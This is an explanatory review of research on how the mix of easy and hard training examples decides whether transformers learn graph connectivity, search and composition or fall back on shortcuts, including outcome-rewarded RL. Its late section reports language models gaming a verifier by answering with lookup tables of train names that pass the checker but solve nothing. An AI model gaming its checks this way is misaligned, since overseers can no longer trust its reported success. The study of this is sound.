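Let b₄ be 1 and the other global weights 0. To get the channel's contribution to the final score of (i, j), we add up its attention scores d(i)d(k) for k = j and for every k within one link of j, counting j again, and divide by n. In the chain, the sums d are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2. For the two ends, the total before dividing is 2 × (2 + 2 + 3) = 14. In the triangles, every d is 3, and the total for two nodes in different triangles is 3 × (3 + 3 + 3 + 3) = 36. The other three weights give the same ordering:

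| Global weight set to 1 | Ends of the chain (connected) | Nodes in different triangles (not connected) |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 3 | 4 |
| b₂ | 6 | 12 |
| b₃ | 7 | 12 |
| b₄ | 14 | 36 |

The unconnected pair has the higher score in every row, so it has the higher score for any nonnegative mixture of the four weights. A network that answers "connected" above some cut-off cannot get both pairs right, wherever the cut-off is. (For a fair comparison, both graphs need the same number of nodes, but adding an isolated node to the chain changes none of these totals.)

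The shortcut therefore helps on the chain and hurts on the triangles. Ye and colleagues also proved a more general result about networks whose outputs are renumbered to match whenever the nodes are renumbered. If such a network is right about every pair up to its full capacity, the part of its weights that determines attention between nodes lies entirely in the local channel.

### How training graphs push the two channels

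Every training graph pushes the local channel's weight upward. A larger local weight can only raise the scores of connected pairs, so it never increases the loss.

The push on the global channel depends on the graph. Suppose a global weight increases slightly, and let D(i, j) be the rate at which this raises the score of pair (i, j). Let φ(i, j) be the probability that the network gives to the pair being connected. In the analysis, a score of z corresponds to the probability φ = 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a positive constant. The loss then changes at the rate

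α × [sum of D over unconnected pairs − sum of D × (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs].

The first sum penalizes false connections. The second rewards raising scores that are still too low, and it shrinks as the network becomes more confident about the connected pairs. Training lowers the global weight if the penalty is larger and raises it if the reward is larger.

In the two triangles, 18 of the 36 entries in the table of answers are connected pairs and 18 are not, counting both orders and each node paired with itself. The global channel raises all 36 scores equally. If the network gives each connected pair a probability of 0.1, the factor (1 − φ)/φ is 9, so the reward is nine times the penalty and the global weight grows. At a probability of 0.5, the reward and penalty are equal. At 0.9, the penalty is nine times the reward and the weight shrinks.

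This reversal divides training into two phases. In the first, the network gives low scores to nearly all pairs, so both channels grow. This phase took about 200 of the 10,000 training steps in the one-layer experiment on eight-node graphs. By the end of it, the network predicts most of the pairs that are easy to connect with high confidence. In the second phase, the outcome depends on the training graphs.

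Training on disconnected graphs within capacity, like the two triangles, now penalizes the global channel, because the local channel already links every connected pair and the global one adds only false connections.

A connected graph beyond the network's capacity has the opposite effect. The five-node chain, for example, has no unconnected pairs, so it never penalizes the global channel. The local channel cannot raise the score for the two end nodes, so φ for that pair stays near zero, and the reward for connecting them stays large until the global channel connects them.

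By the same formula, a training set of only connected graphs would never penalize the global channel, however short the paths were, because the network could answer "connected" every time and be right.

Many random graphs are of neither kind. The 20-node training graphs have about four isolated nodes on average, so very few are connected. A typical beyond-capacity graph in this set has several isolated nodes and one component that contains a long path. During training, the distant pair strengthens the global channel while all the unconnected pairs weaken it. The net effect can still be to strengthen the channel, because if φ is 0.01 for the distant pair, that pair counts 99 times as much as an unconnected pair with the same D.

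A simplified calculation shows where this process stops. Suppose the local channel has handled every pair it can reach, and the global channel raises the scores of all the remaining pairs by the same amount. If a fraction r of those pairs are connected, the reward and the penalty balance when r(1 − φ)/φ = 1 − r, which gives φ = r.

If 1% of the remaining pairs are connected, the global channel settles at a probability of 1% for all of them. This does no harm if the network answers "connected" only when the probability is above 50%. But if 60% are connected, the channel settles at 60% and the network answers "connected" for every remaining pair. In a real random graph, pairs with many links are more likely to be connected, so counting links gives a better guess than treating all the pairs alike.

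Ye and colleagues proved the stricter result that if the penalty exceeds the reward at the point where training settles, the global weights there are exactly zero. The proof assumes training in small steps with a mild penalty on large weights. If training keeps moving between several such points, the result applies to each of them.

The condition in this theorem depends on the network's weights as well as the data, through both D and φ, so someone who knows only the training distribution can't check in advance whether it will hold. The theorem explains why removing beyond-capacity graphs should help, but it doesn't give the share of such graphs at which a particular network will switch from the algorithm to the shortcut.

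### Testing the capacity limit

The researchers first checked the capacity in trained networks. A two-layer Disentangled Transformer trained on 24-node random graphs was at least 99% accurate on new graphs of the same kind for pairs up to 9 links apart, but not for pairs further apart. A three-layer version trained on 64-node random graphs had a limit of 27 links by the same measure. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 links, but with a threshold of 95% accuracy.

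This measurement includes only connected pairs, so it can detect missed connections but not false ones. The standard transformer could therefore be reliable up to nine links on random graphs and still fail on two ten-node chains.

To observe the two channels, Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer Disentangled Transformer on 4,096 random graphs of eight nodes, with a link probability of 0.2. They did not force the weights to be nonnegative or symmetric, but W still came close to the sum of a local part and a global part. They measured each channel's share by finding the closest matrix of this form and comparing the sizes of its parts. The local share rose throughout training. The global share rose and then fell, as the analysis predicts, but it did not disappear.

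### Changing the training graphs

A one-layer network has a capacity of 3. When the researchers repeated the experiment using only graphs of diameter 3 or less, the local channel's share rose to nearly 100% and the global channel did not grow.

They also varied the largest diameter in the training set, and tested each network on two separate chains:

| Largest diameter in training | Two chains of length 2 | Two chains of length 3 |
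|---|---|---|
| 2 (below capacity) | Learned | Not learned |
| 3 (at capacity) | Learned | Learned |
| 4 (above capacity) | Struggled | Struggled |

These outcomes also depended on how densely linked the training graphs were. With a largest diameter of 3, the networks learned the algorithm when the link probability was between about 0.1 and 0.32.

The first row shows that the training graphs can also be too easy. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure on longer chains to transformers' general difficulty with length generalization. The one-layer formula suggests how it can happen here. If the local channel's attention scores are just S = A, the network produces A + A², which is enough for every graph of diameter 2, so those graphs don't require the A³ term. The mix of training graphs also mattered in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, in which Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained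 small transformers to search graphs with one-way links.

A training set does not have to be free of beyond-capacity graphs. Ye and colleagues mixed within-capacity and beyond-capacity graphs in different proportions and tested the networks on two-chain graphs. The local channel's share fell as the proportion of beyond-capacity graphs grew, but the networks still solved every test graph as long as that share was above roughly 90%. Below this level, accuracy on individual pairs fell linearly with the local share.

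This tolerance fits the simplified calculation above, in which a few distant pairs leave a global contribution too small to change any answers. But it conflicts with the strictest reading of the proofs, in which any positive score counts as "connected", so even a trace of the global channel causes errors. The trained networks could have negative weights, however, which might cancel small false scores.

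The share of graphs beyond a network's capacity can be much larger than the share of node pairs beyond it. An eight-node graph with a five-node chain and three isolated nodes is beyond the capacity of a one-layer network. But only 2 of its 64 ordered pairs, the chain's two ends in either order, are beyond capacity. If half the training graphs were like this and the rest were within capacity, only about 1.6% of all pairs would be beyond capacity.

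Finally, the researchers retrained the standard two-layer transformer that had failed on the chains and cliques, using only 20-node random graphs with a diameter of 9 or less. This time it learned to solve the two ten-node chains, while a network trained on unrestricted graphs did not. It also did better on the two cliques. Both networks had the same architecture, so a lack of layers did not cause the original failure.

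Removing graphs with long, thin components from the training set improved the network's answers on cliques, where every connected pair of nodes is directly linked, even though none of the removed graphs resembled a clique. We would expect this if training on distant pairs of nodes had reinforced a link-counting rule that the network also applied to other graphs.

### How much the theory covers

The experiments relax several of the assumptions in the proofs. Training did not force the weights to be nonnegative, yet the capacity limit appeared where the theory predicts. Training also did not impose the renumbering symmetry, but both the simplified and the standard transformers came close to satisfying it. The standard transformers added their results to a residual stream and had small networks after each attention step, which the theory leaves out. They kept the simplified rule for attention,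 which sets negative scores to zero instead of converting all scores into weights that sum to one.

Other assumptions remain untested. The analysis of training uses a particular formula to turn scores into probabilities, and the researchers did not vary that formula on its own. All the training graphs were random graphs of at most 64 nodes, with every possible link equally likely. The networks received each graph as a complete table, whereas a language model usually reads a list of links in a text. Several experiments used graphs slightly smaller than the size that guarantees the capacity bound (8 nodes for one layer, 20 for two and 64 for three), although the bound may well hold at those sizes.

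Filtering the training set also requires knowing the network's capacity and the difficulty of each example. Both are easy to calculate for graph connectivity but hard to calculate for most tasks that people give to language models.

The experiment with 20-node graphs raises a further difficulty for the explanation. Ye and colleagues say that the outcome depends on whether most of the training graphs are within capacity, and most of the graphs in this training set were. A graph in the set is beyond the capacity of a two-layer network only if it contains a ten-link chain with no shorter route between its ends. The expected number of such chains is less than 0.2 per graph, so fewer than one graph in five can be beyond capacity. Yet the network failed when the training set included these graphs and succeeded when it did not. A fairly small minority of hard examples can evidently be enough to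 sustain a shortcut.

The other difficulty is that deeper networks failed too. Three layers have a capacity of 27, and no two nodes in a 20-node graph can be more than 19 links apart. None of the training graphs was too hard for a three-layer network, so there should have been no pressure from beyond-capacity graphs. Ye and colleagues suggest that deeper networks lack training graphs at the limit of their capacity, like the one-layer network trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2. But that network still solved chains of the same length as the paths in its training graphs. Paths of nine links do occur in the 20-node training graphs, though not often, so by the same reasoning the deeper networks should have solved the ten-node chains.

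## Why both easy and hard examples are needed

The three-layer networks that Ye and colleagues trained may have failed on ten-node chains because nine-link paths were rare in their training graphs. Experiments on a related task suggest that such rarity alone can cause failure.

A network trained on too few hard examples tends to learn a shortcut. Without enough easy examples, it may learn nothing and do no better than guessing, even on the training distribution.

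### Too few hard examples

Saparov and colleagues gave small transformers a list of one-way links, a start node and a goal node. The network had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a network must search to make the right choice. If P is the path to the goal, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the other paths from the start that share no later node with P, then

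lookahead = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|),

where |P| is the number of links in P. For example, take the links 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3, with start 8 and goal 6. The right path, 8→3→6, and the wrong one, 8→4→1, both have two links, so the lookahead is 2. Without the link 4→1, it would be 1, because the wrong path would end after one step and the network could rule it out there.

The researchers generated graphs in three ways. For the naive distribution, they put up to 41 nodes in a row, linked each node to between one and four random earlier nodes, and picked a start and a goal at random. Long searches are rare in such graphs. Following a link backwards leads to a random earlier node, on average half as far along the row, so getting from the last of 41 nodes to the first takes only about four steps. A high lookahead also requires a second long path from the same start, and each extra step makes finding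 two such paths much less likely. Most naive graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and Saparov and colleagues describe values above 6 as astronomically unlikely.

In the star distribution, chains of equal length lead out from the start, and one of them ends at the goal. For the balanced distribution, the researchers chose the lookahead first, with every value up to 20 equally common. They laid out a path of that length to the goal and added wrong paths that were at least as long. Then they added more nodes and links, so that a model could not work out the answer from the number of links at a node.

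They trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million examples from each distribution, and another on balanced graphs with a lookahead of at most 12. The table shows the models' accuracy on new naive graphs and on new balanced graphs with various lookaheads.

| Training graphs | Naive | 4 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 93% | 26% | 33% | 51% | 52% | 49% |
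| Star | 65% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 53% | 49% |

The network trained on naive graphs seems to have been guessing once the lookahead passed 4. A graph of 41 nodes has room for at most eight paths of five links from the start, four of ten links, or two of twenty. The actual number varies from graph to graph, and picking a path at random would be right roughly a quarter of the time for five links, a third for ten and half for twenty. The network scored 26%, 33% and 49%.

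The model had therefore learned a shortcut, a search of about four steps that gets 99% of naive graphs right. Like the rule that works out a carry from only k columns, this search is exact up to a limit and fails beyond it. Some training graphs had a lookahead of 5, but they were too rare for errors on them to add much to the average loss.

The network trained on stars had the opposite weakness. It handled long searches but got only 65% of naive graphs right, although most need just one or two steps. About three-eighths of the nodes in a naive graph have more than one incoming link, while no node in a star does. Training examples therefore have to vary in structure as well as difficulty.

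### How far the search reaches

Saparov and colleagues traced which attention steps affected the answers and found that the networks trained on balanced graphs used a parallel algorithm, which they call path merging. The token for each node stores a set of other nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, the token attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. For example, if node 1's set contains node 3, and node 3's set contains node 5, then node 1's set gains node 5. The reach of the sets can double with every layer, so six layers are more than enough for 20 steps.

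The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had layers to spare, so training did not penalize this. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 generalized only slightly further. Its accuracy was 99% at lookahead 13 and 96% at 14, then fell to 84% at 15 and to chance by 17. The same architecture can learn to search 20 steps ahead, but the hardest training examples here required only 12. Similarly, the one-layer connectivity networks trained on graphs of diameter 2 failed on chains of length 3.

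### Larger graphs

Balanced training worked less reliably as the graphs grew. The researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starts for each graph size, using 236 million examples, and the share that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution shrank towards zero. These failures look more like learning nothing than learning a shortcut. In a related experiment, networks stayed for a long time at a loss near 1, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 37%.

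Making the networks larger did not solve the problem. On 31-node graphs, larger networks reached this plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much training a network needed to get past it. Having the networks write out the search did not solve it either. Three-layer networks could learn to predict each move of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another. They still struggled as the graphs grew, and larger networks needed more computation to learn the task. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scaling up transformers would not lead to robust search, though they said that much larger networks might still manage it and that a curriculum, which moves from easy examples to hard ones, might help.

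Later studies qualify this conclusion but don't overturn it. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained transformers on one fixed graph at a time. The input was only the names of two nodes, so the network had to store the graph in its weights. Larger networks did better on grids but did not improve as much on graphs made of many separate chains. In a grid of one-way links, each node has coordinates, and a path exists from one node to another exactly when no coordinate decreases. A network can solve the whole task by learning and comparing the coordinates, but separate chains have no such simple layout.

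Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from written-out searches and then make valid moves on any graph with the same number of nodes. The training graphs all had the same shape, with the node names shuffled. A single shape can be enough because each written move depends only on the current node's links and the record of earlier moves, so no move requires a long search. Ma and Sojoudi tested the result on 64,325 search states from random graphs of 16 nodes. The last states the network got right were those where a node had a link back to the node the search had come from, a pattern missing from the training graphs.

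The proof fixes the first layer and parts of the second in advance and starts training from specially chosen weights, so it does not settle whether ordinary training would work for larger graphs.

### No easy examples

Naive graphs are nearly all easy. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, in which every training example is hard, in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*.

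In their task, the network starts with one of N items and looks it up in a series of tables. Half of the tables, σ₁ to σₖ, are part of the input and change at random from one example to the next. The other half, π₁ to πₖ, are hidden. They stay the same throughout, and the network has to learn them. The correct answer for item x is

f(x) = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …)).

Each table is a permutation, so it never sends two items to the same place. Wang and colleagues compare the task to working out when John plays from a text that says only that he is a quarterback and the football game is on Sunday. The reader has to supply the fact that quarterbacks play football.

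When k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution. The first layer combines each hidden table with the input table that follows it, which gives 1-fold compositions. The later layers combine these in pairs into 2-fold compositions, then 4-fold ones, and so on, as in Liu and colleagues' construction for automata.

A network with enough layers may still be unable to learn the task from k-fold examples alone. Wang and colleagues proved this for statistical-query learners, which receive only averages over the training distribution, each accurate to within some tolerance τ. Gradient descent is similar because it adjusts the weights using averages over many examples.

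The proof shows that the learner needs either at least N^(ck) queries or a tolerance of at most N^(−ck), where c is a positive constant. The error of an average over n examples shrinks as 1/√n, so a tolerance this small requires exponentially many examples in k. But a learner with unlimited computation could identify the hidden tables from about kN log N examples.

To see why the averages are so uninformative, suppose there are five items and a network follows the correct procedure, but its version of each hidden table is right for only three of them. On 1-fold examples, it is right 60% of the time. On longer ones, a single wrong lookup takes it to the wrong item, and because the input tables are random, it then has little chance of getting back to the right one.

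In general, let aᵢ be the fraction of items for which the network's version of table i is right, and let rᵢ = (N·aᵢ − 1)/(N − 1). This is 1 for a perfect table and 0 for one that is no better than chance. The network's accuracy is then

1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.

In the example, each r is 0.5, so the advantage over guessing halves with every further pair of tables:

| Pairs of tables (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
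|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 25% | 20.3% | 20.001% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy. At k = 16, the advantage over guessing is so small that even an average over a billion examples has a sampling error of about the same size. If just one table is no better than chance, the product is zero, so improving the others makes no difference. On 1-fold examples, every improvement to a table directly raises accuracy.

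Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer on the 4-fold task. It learned the task when trained on 100,000 examples divided equally among 1-fold, 2-fold and 4-fold compositions, but not when trained only on 4-fold examples.

### How easy examples make hard ones learnable

Wang and colleagues proved that training no longer needs exponential resources when easier examples are added. In one version of the proof, training goes through the levels in order. At the start, the network's attention is spread evenly over all positions. Averaging over many 1-fold examples cancels out the effects of unrelated input tables, leaving the connection between each item and its entry in the hidden table. One large training step is enough for the first layer to learn every hidden table.

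The second layer is then much easier to train than it would have been at the start, because it only has to combine two results the first layer already provides. The 2-fold examples now give it a clear signal. Each later level depends on the one before in the same way, and the number of examples needed is roughly k⁴N⁶, which is polynomial in both k and N.

In the other version, training mixes all the levels from the start. The layers still learn in order, because an untrained layer outputs an even average of its inputs, which contains no information about the answer. The layers above it receive no useful signal until that layer has learned its own level.

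Both proofs use a simplified design in which the part of each layer that copies information is fixed in advance and each level has its own output. In experiments with this design, the ordered version learned 16-fold compositions and the mixed version learned 8-fold ones. The standard transformer in the 4-fold experiment had neither simplification.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found a similar effect in a search task that looks simple. In a path-star graph, arms of equal length lead out from a start node, and the network must write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the first node requires a choice, and the network has to work back along the links from the target to choose correctly. During training, however, the network always receives the correct previous node, so it can find every later node by looking up one link. These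 lookups are easy examples, but they don't help the network learn to work backwards.

When all the training graphs were the same size, the networks picked an arm at random, even with only nine nodes. Mixing arms of different lengths made the task learnable, whereas mixing numbers of arms did not seem to help. Frydenlund's explanation is that a short arm requires part of the same backward search as a long one. This also fits the success of the star-trained network above, which had learned from arms of many lengths. But none of Frydenlund's remedies kept working as the graphs grew, which agrees with what Saparov and colleagues found.

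### Order or mixture

If a mixture of easy and hard examples works as well as an ordered curriculum, the difficulty levels in the training set matter more than their order. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) supports this for language models trained further on synthetic deduction problems. For a fixed amount of training, going from easy to hard had no consistent advantage over random order. But these models had already learned from a great deal of text, so they may not have needed to start with easy problems.

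In other cases, order makes a large difference. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes training a language model on tasks written as graphs and tasks written in ordinary language. The model reached 78.2% accuracy on the ordinary-language tasks when it trained on graphs first, but only 38.2% when the two were mixed, with the same amount of training. It also reached only 38.2% when it started with computer code instead of graphs, apparently because it had learned too little from the code before moving on. These stages differ in form, not in the number of reasoning steps, so the result is only indirect evidence about difficulty.

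The gaps between difficulty levels may matter too. For reinforcement learning, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that large jumps in difficulty delay learning, while progress on one level helps the model learn the next when the levels are closely spaced.

Even training that moves gradually from easy to hard examples can produce a shortcut. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to track a counter that returns to zero after a fixed number of steps. At first the networks wrote out the counter's state after every input. The researchers then removed the written states one at a time, until the networks gave only the final answer. They found that training on a single mixture of short and long written solutions may work without this schedule.

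But as the networks wrote out fewer states, they did worse on inputs with unusual totals. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to parallel solutions like those Liu and colleagues described.

### When hard examples teach a shortcut

Wang and colleagues' network learned nothing from the 4-fold examples, whereas the graphs that were too hard for Ye and colleagues' networks led them to count links. The outcome depends on whether a simple rule does better than guessing on the hard examples.

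Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, produced both outcomes with the same task, deciding whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. On graphs of 24 nodes with 24 random links, a transformer exceeded 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. The researchers present evidence that it used shortcuts, such as the number of links at each node.

They then designed graphs on which such rules are useless. Each graph was either one ring of 2n nodes, with the two nodes in question on opposite sides, or two separate rings of n nodes, with one of the two nodes in each. Every node had the same number of links, and any n − 1 of the links looked the same in both cases, so a network had to combine at least n links to do better than guessing. The training needed grew roughly exponentially with n for networks of 10, 25 and 85 million weights. The smallest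 network failed to learn the task for n = 7 within 100,000 steps.

Each ring or 4-fold composition had a single answer at full difficulty, so the training data included no easier versions of the same problem. In the connectivity experiments, the training loss covered every pair of nodes in a graph, so every hard graph also supplied easy examples. A chain of ten nodes, for instance, contains nine pairs one link apart, eight pairs two links apart, and so on up to a single pair nine links apart.

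Easier examples can lead a network towards the algorithm only on problems within its capacity, so the right training set depends on the network. Graphs with paths of more than nine links pushed the two-layer connectivity networks towards a shortcut. But these graphs are within the capacity of a three-layer network, so they are useful hard examples for it, and it would probably need more of them.

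## When only the final answer is rewarded

In the experiments so far, training compared a network's output with the correct one. Developers of language models now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solution to a problem and a program checks only the final answer. The reward R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes rewarded solutions more likely.

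A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution gets an advantage

A = (R − m) / d,

where m is the group's average reward and d is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A careful derivation and a lucky guess get the same advantage if both end in the right answer, as *PAPO* (2026) points out. If all the solutions in a group are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the group teaches the model nothing.

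Many procedures can therefore earn the same reward, and the model learns only from solutions it happens to write. The training distribution still matters because the difficulty of the problems affects how often the model succeeds and by what methods.

### Two chains

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, worked out this effect for a small task. The input lists, in any order, the links of two separate one-way chains of n nodes each, followed by a start node. The model must name the last node of the chain that contains the start node. It writes one node at a time and stops when it writes the last node of either chain. It earns the reward if it stops at the right one, so guessing between the two ends succeeds half the time.

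Unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for every n without writing intermediate steps. A transformer that did so could also track the five rearranged objects in Liu and colleagues' study. The same limit holds if the model can write only a fixed number of steps. But if it can write as many steps as the chain requires, one layer is enough. At each step, attention finds the link that leaves the current node, and the model writes the node at the other end.

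A model can also reach the end of the correct chain by wandering. Suppose it usually steps backward, sometimes steps forward, and almost never switches to the other chain. It will eventually reach the end and earn the same reward. If it steps forward a quarter of the time, getting from the first to the last node of an 11-node chain takes 88,552 steps on average, instead of 10. Wandering is useless in practice, even though it is not a shortcut, and rewarding only the final answer does not directly discourage it.

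### Why short distances matter

Ran-Milo and colleagues start from a model that steps forward slightly more often than backward and sometimes jumps to an unrelated node. They prove that after such a jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. Its probability of finishing at the right end from node v is therefore

S(v) = (1 − h(v)) × S₀(v) + ½ × h(v),

where h(v) is the probability of at least one jump and S₀(v) is the probability of success if there is none.

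As a simplified example of how this affects learning, suppose the model jumps with probability 20% at each step and otherwise goes forward. The table gives its success rate and how much that rate would rise if training reduced the probability of a jump to 19%.

| Links from start to end | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 66.4% | 55.4% | 50.6% | 50.0007% |
| Gain in percentage points | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0006 |

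When it starts 50 links away, the model almost always jumps at some point, so a small improvement barely changes its reward. The training signal shrinks exponentially with distance, much as it did for Wang and colleagues' supervised learners.

The jumps are also why training favours the direct route even though the reward ignores length. A model that keeps stepping backward takes more steps, so it has more chances to jump. The proof therefore assumes that the model starts with some minimum probability of jumping between chains. Without that minimum, the model might already be close to a solution, perhaps the one that wanders backward.

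Ran-Milo and colleagues define the *s-simplicity mass* of a training distribution as the probability that the start is at most s links from the end, and use it to state how many easy examples are enough. If chains have ten nodes and all nine possible starts are equally likely, the 3-simplicity mass is 1/3.

Their first theorem covers training sets in which a share c of the examples start within a fixed distance s of the end. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), each step goes forward with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any start, even one further from the end than any in training. For a whole walk of n steps to be reliable, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the training time grows roughly as n⁴, which is still polynomial. The theorem also requires all the other examples to start far from the end, with none in between, but the researchers think only their method of proof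 requires this.

The second theorem covers training sets in which every start is more than a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. The model's output probabilities then stay within ε of their initial values until a training time of ε²e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant. Learning therefore becomes exponentially slow as the chains get longer.

What the model learns near the end of a chain also works from distant starts, because this one-layer model chooses each step using only the links and the current node. It is equally likely to step forward from anywhere along the chain, apart from small differences near the ends.

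The proofs fix part of the network and use exact averages instead of samples. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained one-layer models without these simplifications. When trained on starting points at most four links from the end of 12-node chains, the models solved every test problem by the direct route, including those that started up to 11 links away. The models could write only slightly more steps than a chain has nodes, so long wandering walks could not have succeeded. The result is therefore weak evidence of a preference for the direct route.

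### Equation puzzles for language models

The same researchers then used GRPO to train two language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on puzzles with 15 variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Shuffled equations define most variables in terms of one or two others, and at least one equation gives a value directly. The model has to find the value of a target variable. A puzzle's difficulty level depends on the length of the longest chain of dependent equations leading to the target. The reward depended only on the final answer and the required format. The table gives accuracy at the hardest level.

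| Training puzzles | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Uniform mix of all levels | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Uniform mix up to level 10 of 15 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing gets half the puzzles right, and 52.9% on 1,000 test puzzles is less than two standard errors above that. The models therefore learned almost nothing from training on the hardest level alone, not even a shortcut. This is probably because no simple rule does much better than guessing on these puzzles, as with the rings that Abbe and colleagues designed. A random guess still earns a reward half the time, but the reward doesn't depend on what the model wrote beforehand.

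The mixed training sets were also more varied, which could have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers compared two training sets that each had three levels, with a third of the puzzles at level 15. Qwen reached 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15.

In another experiment, they took a much smaller model that had already seen written solutions to arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 operations, trained it further with GRPO, and tested it on problems of 20 operations. It solved 43.15% after training only on 20-operation problems, 84.77% after training on 10 to 20 operations, and 78.68% after training on 10 to 17. A problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts gave the right answer, so even the lowest score may include many lucky guesses. In the variety check, the model solved 80.20% after training on problems of 10, 13, 17 and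 20 operations, and 48.22% after training on 17 to 20. The "simple" problems in this experiment were at the limit of what the model had already seen, so whether an example is simple depends on the model.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also looked at how the trained model solved a version of its puzzles in which the relevant equations form a single chain. They expected it to trace the chain back from the target to a known value, then calculate forward. GPT-5.1 judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions described this procedure. That check covers only what the model wrote, which may differ from the computation that produced its answer.

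### Examples can be too simple

Training on only very simple equation puzzles also failed to prepare the models for the hardest level, whereas starts of up to four links were enough in the two-chain task. This may be because the one-layer model has to apply the same rule at every step, while a language model can learn to treat short and long puzzles differently. Very simple puzzles may also leave out steps that harder ones require.

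*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise example of a model failing to learn a step that its training never required. The model explores a hidden tree in which every node has k branches or none. It can see only the current node and whether that node is a dead end or the goal, and it earns a reward for reaching the goal. After training on one-level trees, the model has learned to leave a dead end and to avoid branches it has tried. It has not learned to go back up from a node after trying all of that node's branches, which one-level trees never require, so its success rate on trees of l levels is at most proportional to 1/k^(l−1). After further training on two-level trees, it can search trees of any depth up to a preset maximum.

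The same study considers goals that are more likely to lie down some branches than others. Infinitely many procedures always find the goal, and all of them earn the full reward. Only one is best if the reward is multiplied by γ, a number slightly less than 1, for each extra step. That procedure still searches the whole tree if necessary, but tries the likelier branches first. If the goal is down the left branch 90% of the time and down the right branch otherwise, going left first takes 1.2 steps on average and going right first takes 2.8. In experiments with γ = 0.9, training produced a search that tries branches in this order.

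But if γ is too small, the best procedure can be a shortcut. For example, a two-level tree might have three branches at each node that lead to the goal with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. With γ = 0.7, the model gets a higher expected reward by leaving the first branch without checking its least likely leaf, because it then reaches every later leaf two steps sooner. However, it would never find a goal at the leaf it skipped. The proof therefore requires γ to be closer to 1 when the least likely leaf is rarer.

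### When the checker accepts a shortcut

A checker can also reward answers that don't solve the intended task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a rule that separates them. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But a checker that tests the answer only on the given trains will also accept a lookup table, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", which is useless for any other train.

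To detect these lists, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars, so they counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones.

On 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty, the models together produced 40 shortcuts at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI reasoning model tested, produced about three-quarters of the shortcuts, while the full GPT-5 produced four. Difficulty alone was not enough to cause shortcuts, since GPT-5-mini solved only 8% of the hardest tasks at its low reasoning setting but produced no shortcuts. It produced 32 at the medium setting and 84 at the high setting. The extra reasoning may have helped it find the loophole.

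Models without this kind of reinforcement learning produced no shortcuts. OpenAI has not published its training methods, so the researchers had to assume which of its models were in that group. Some models with such training, including the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, also produced none. Its successor, Olmo 3.1, was trained with reinforcement learning for longer and produced 13 shortcuts.

A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives clearer evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight Olmo model on the same tasks, one with the ordinary checker and one with a checker that renamed the trains. With the ordinary checker, the two measures of success diverged after about 250 steps, and after 500 steps the model's reward was about 3.5 points higher, out of 10, than it would have been with renaming. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero, so the choice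 of checker caused the difference.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) similarly reports that models trained with flawed data or a flawed checker learned to exploit the flaw and had weaker reasoning ability than models trained without it.

### Lucky answers to hard problems

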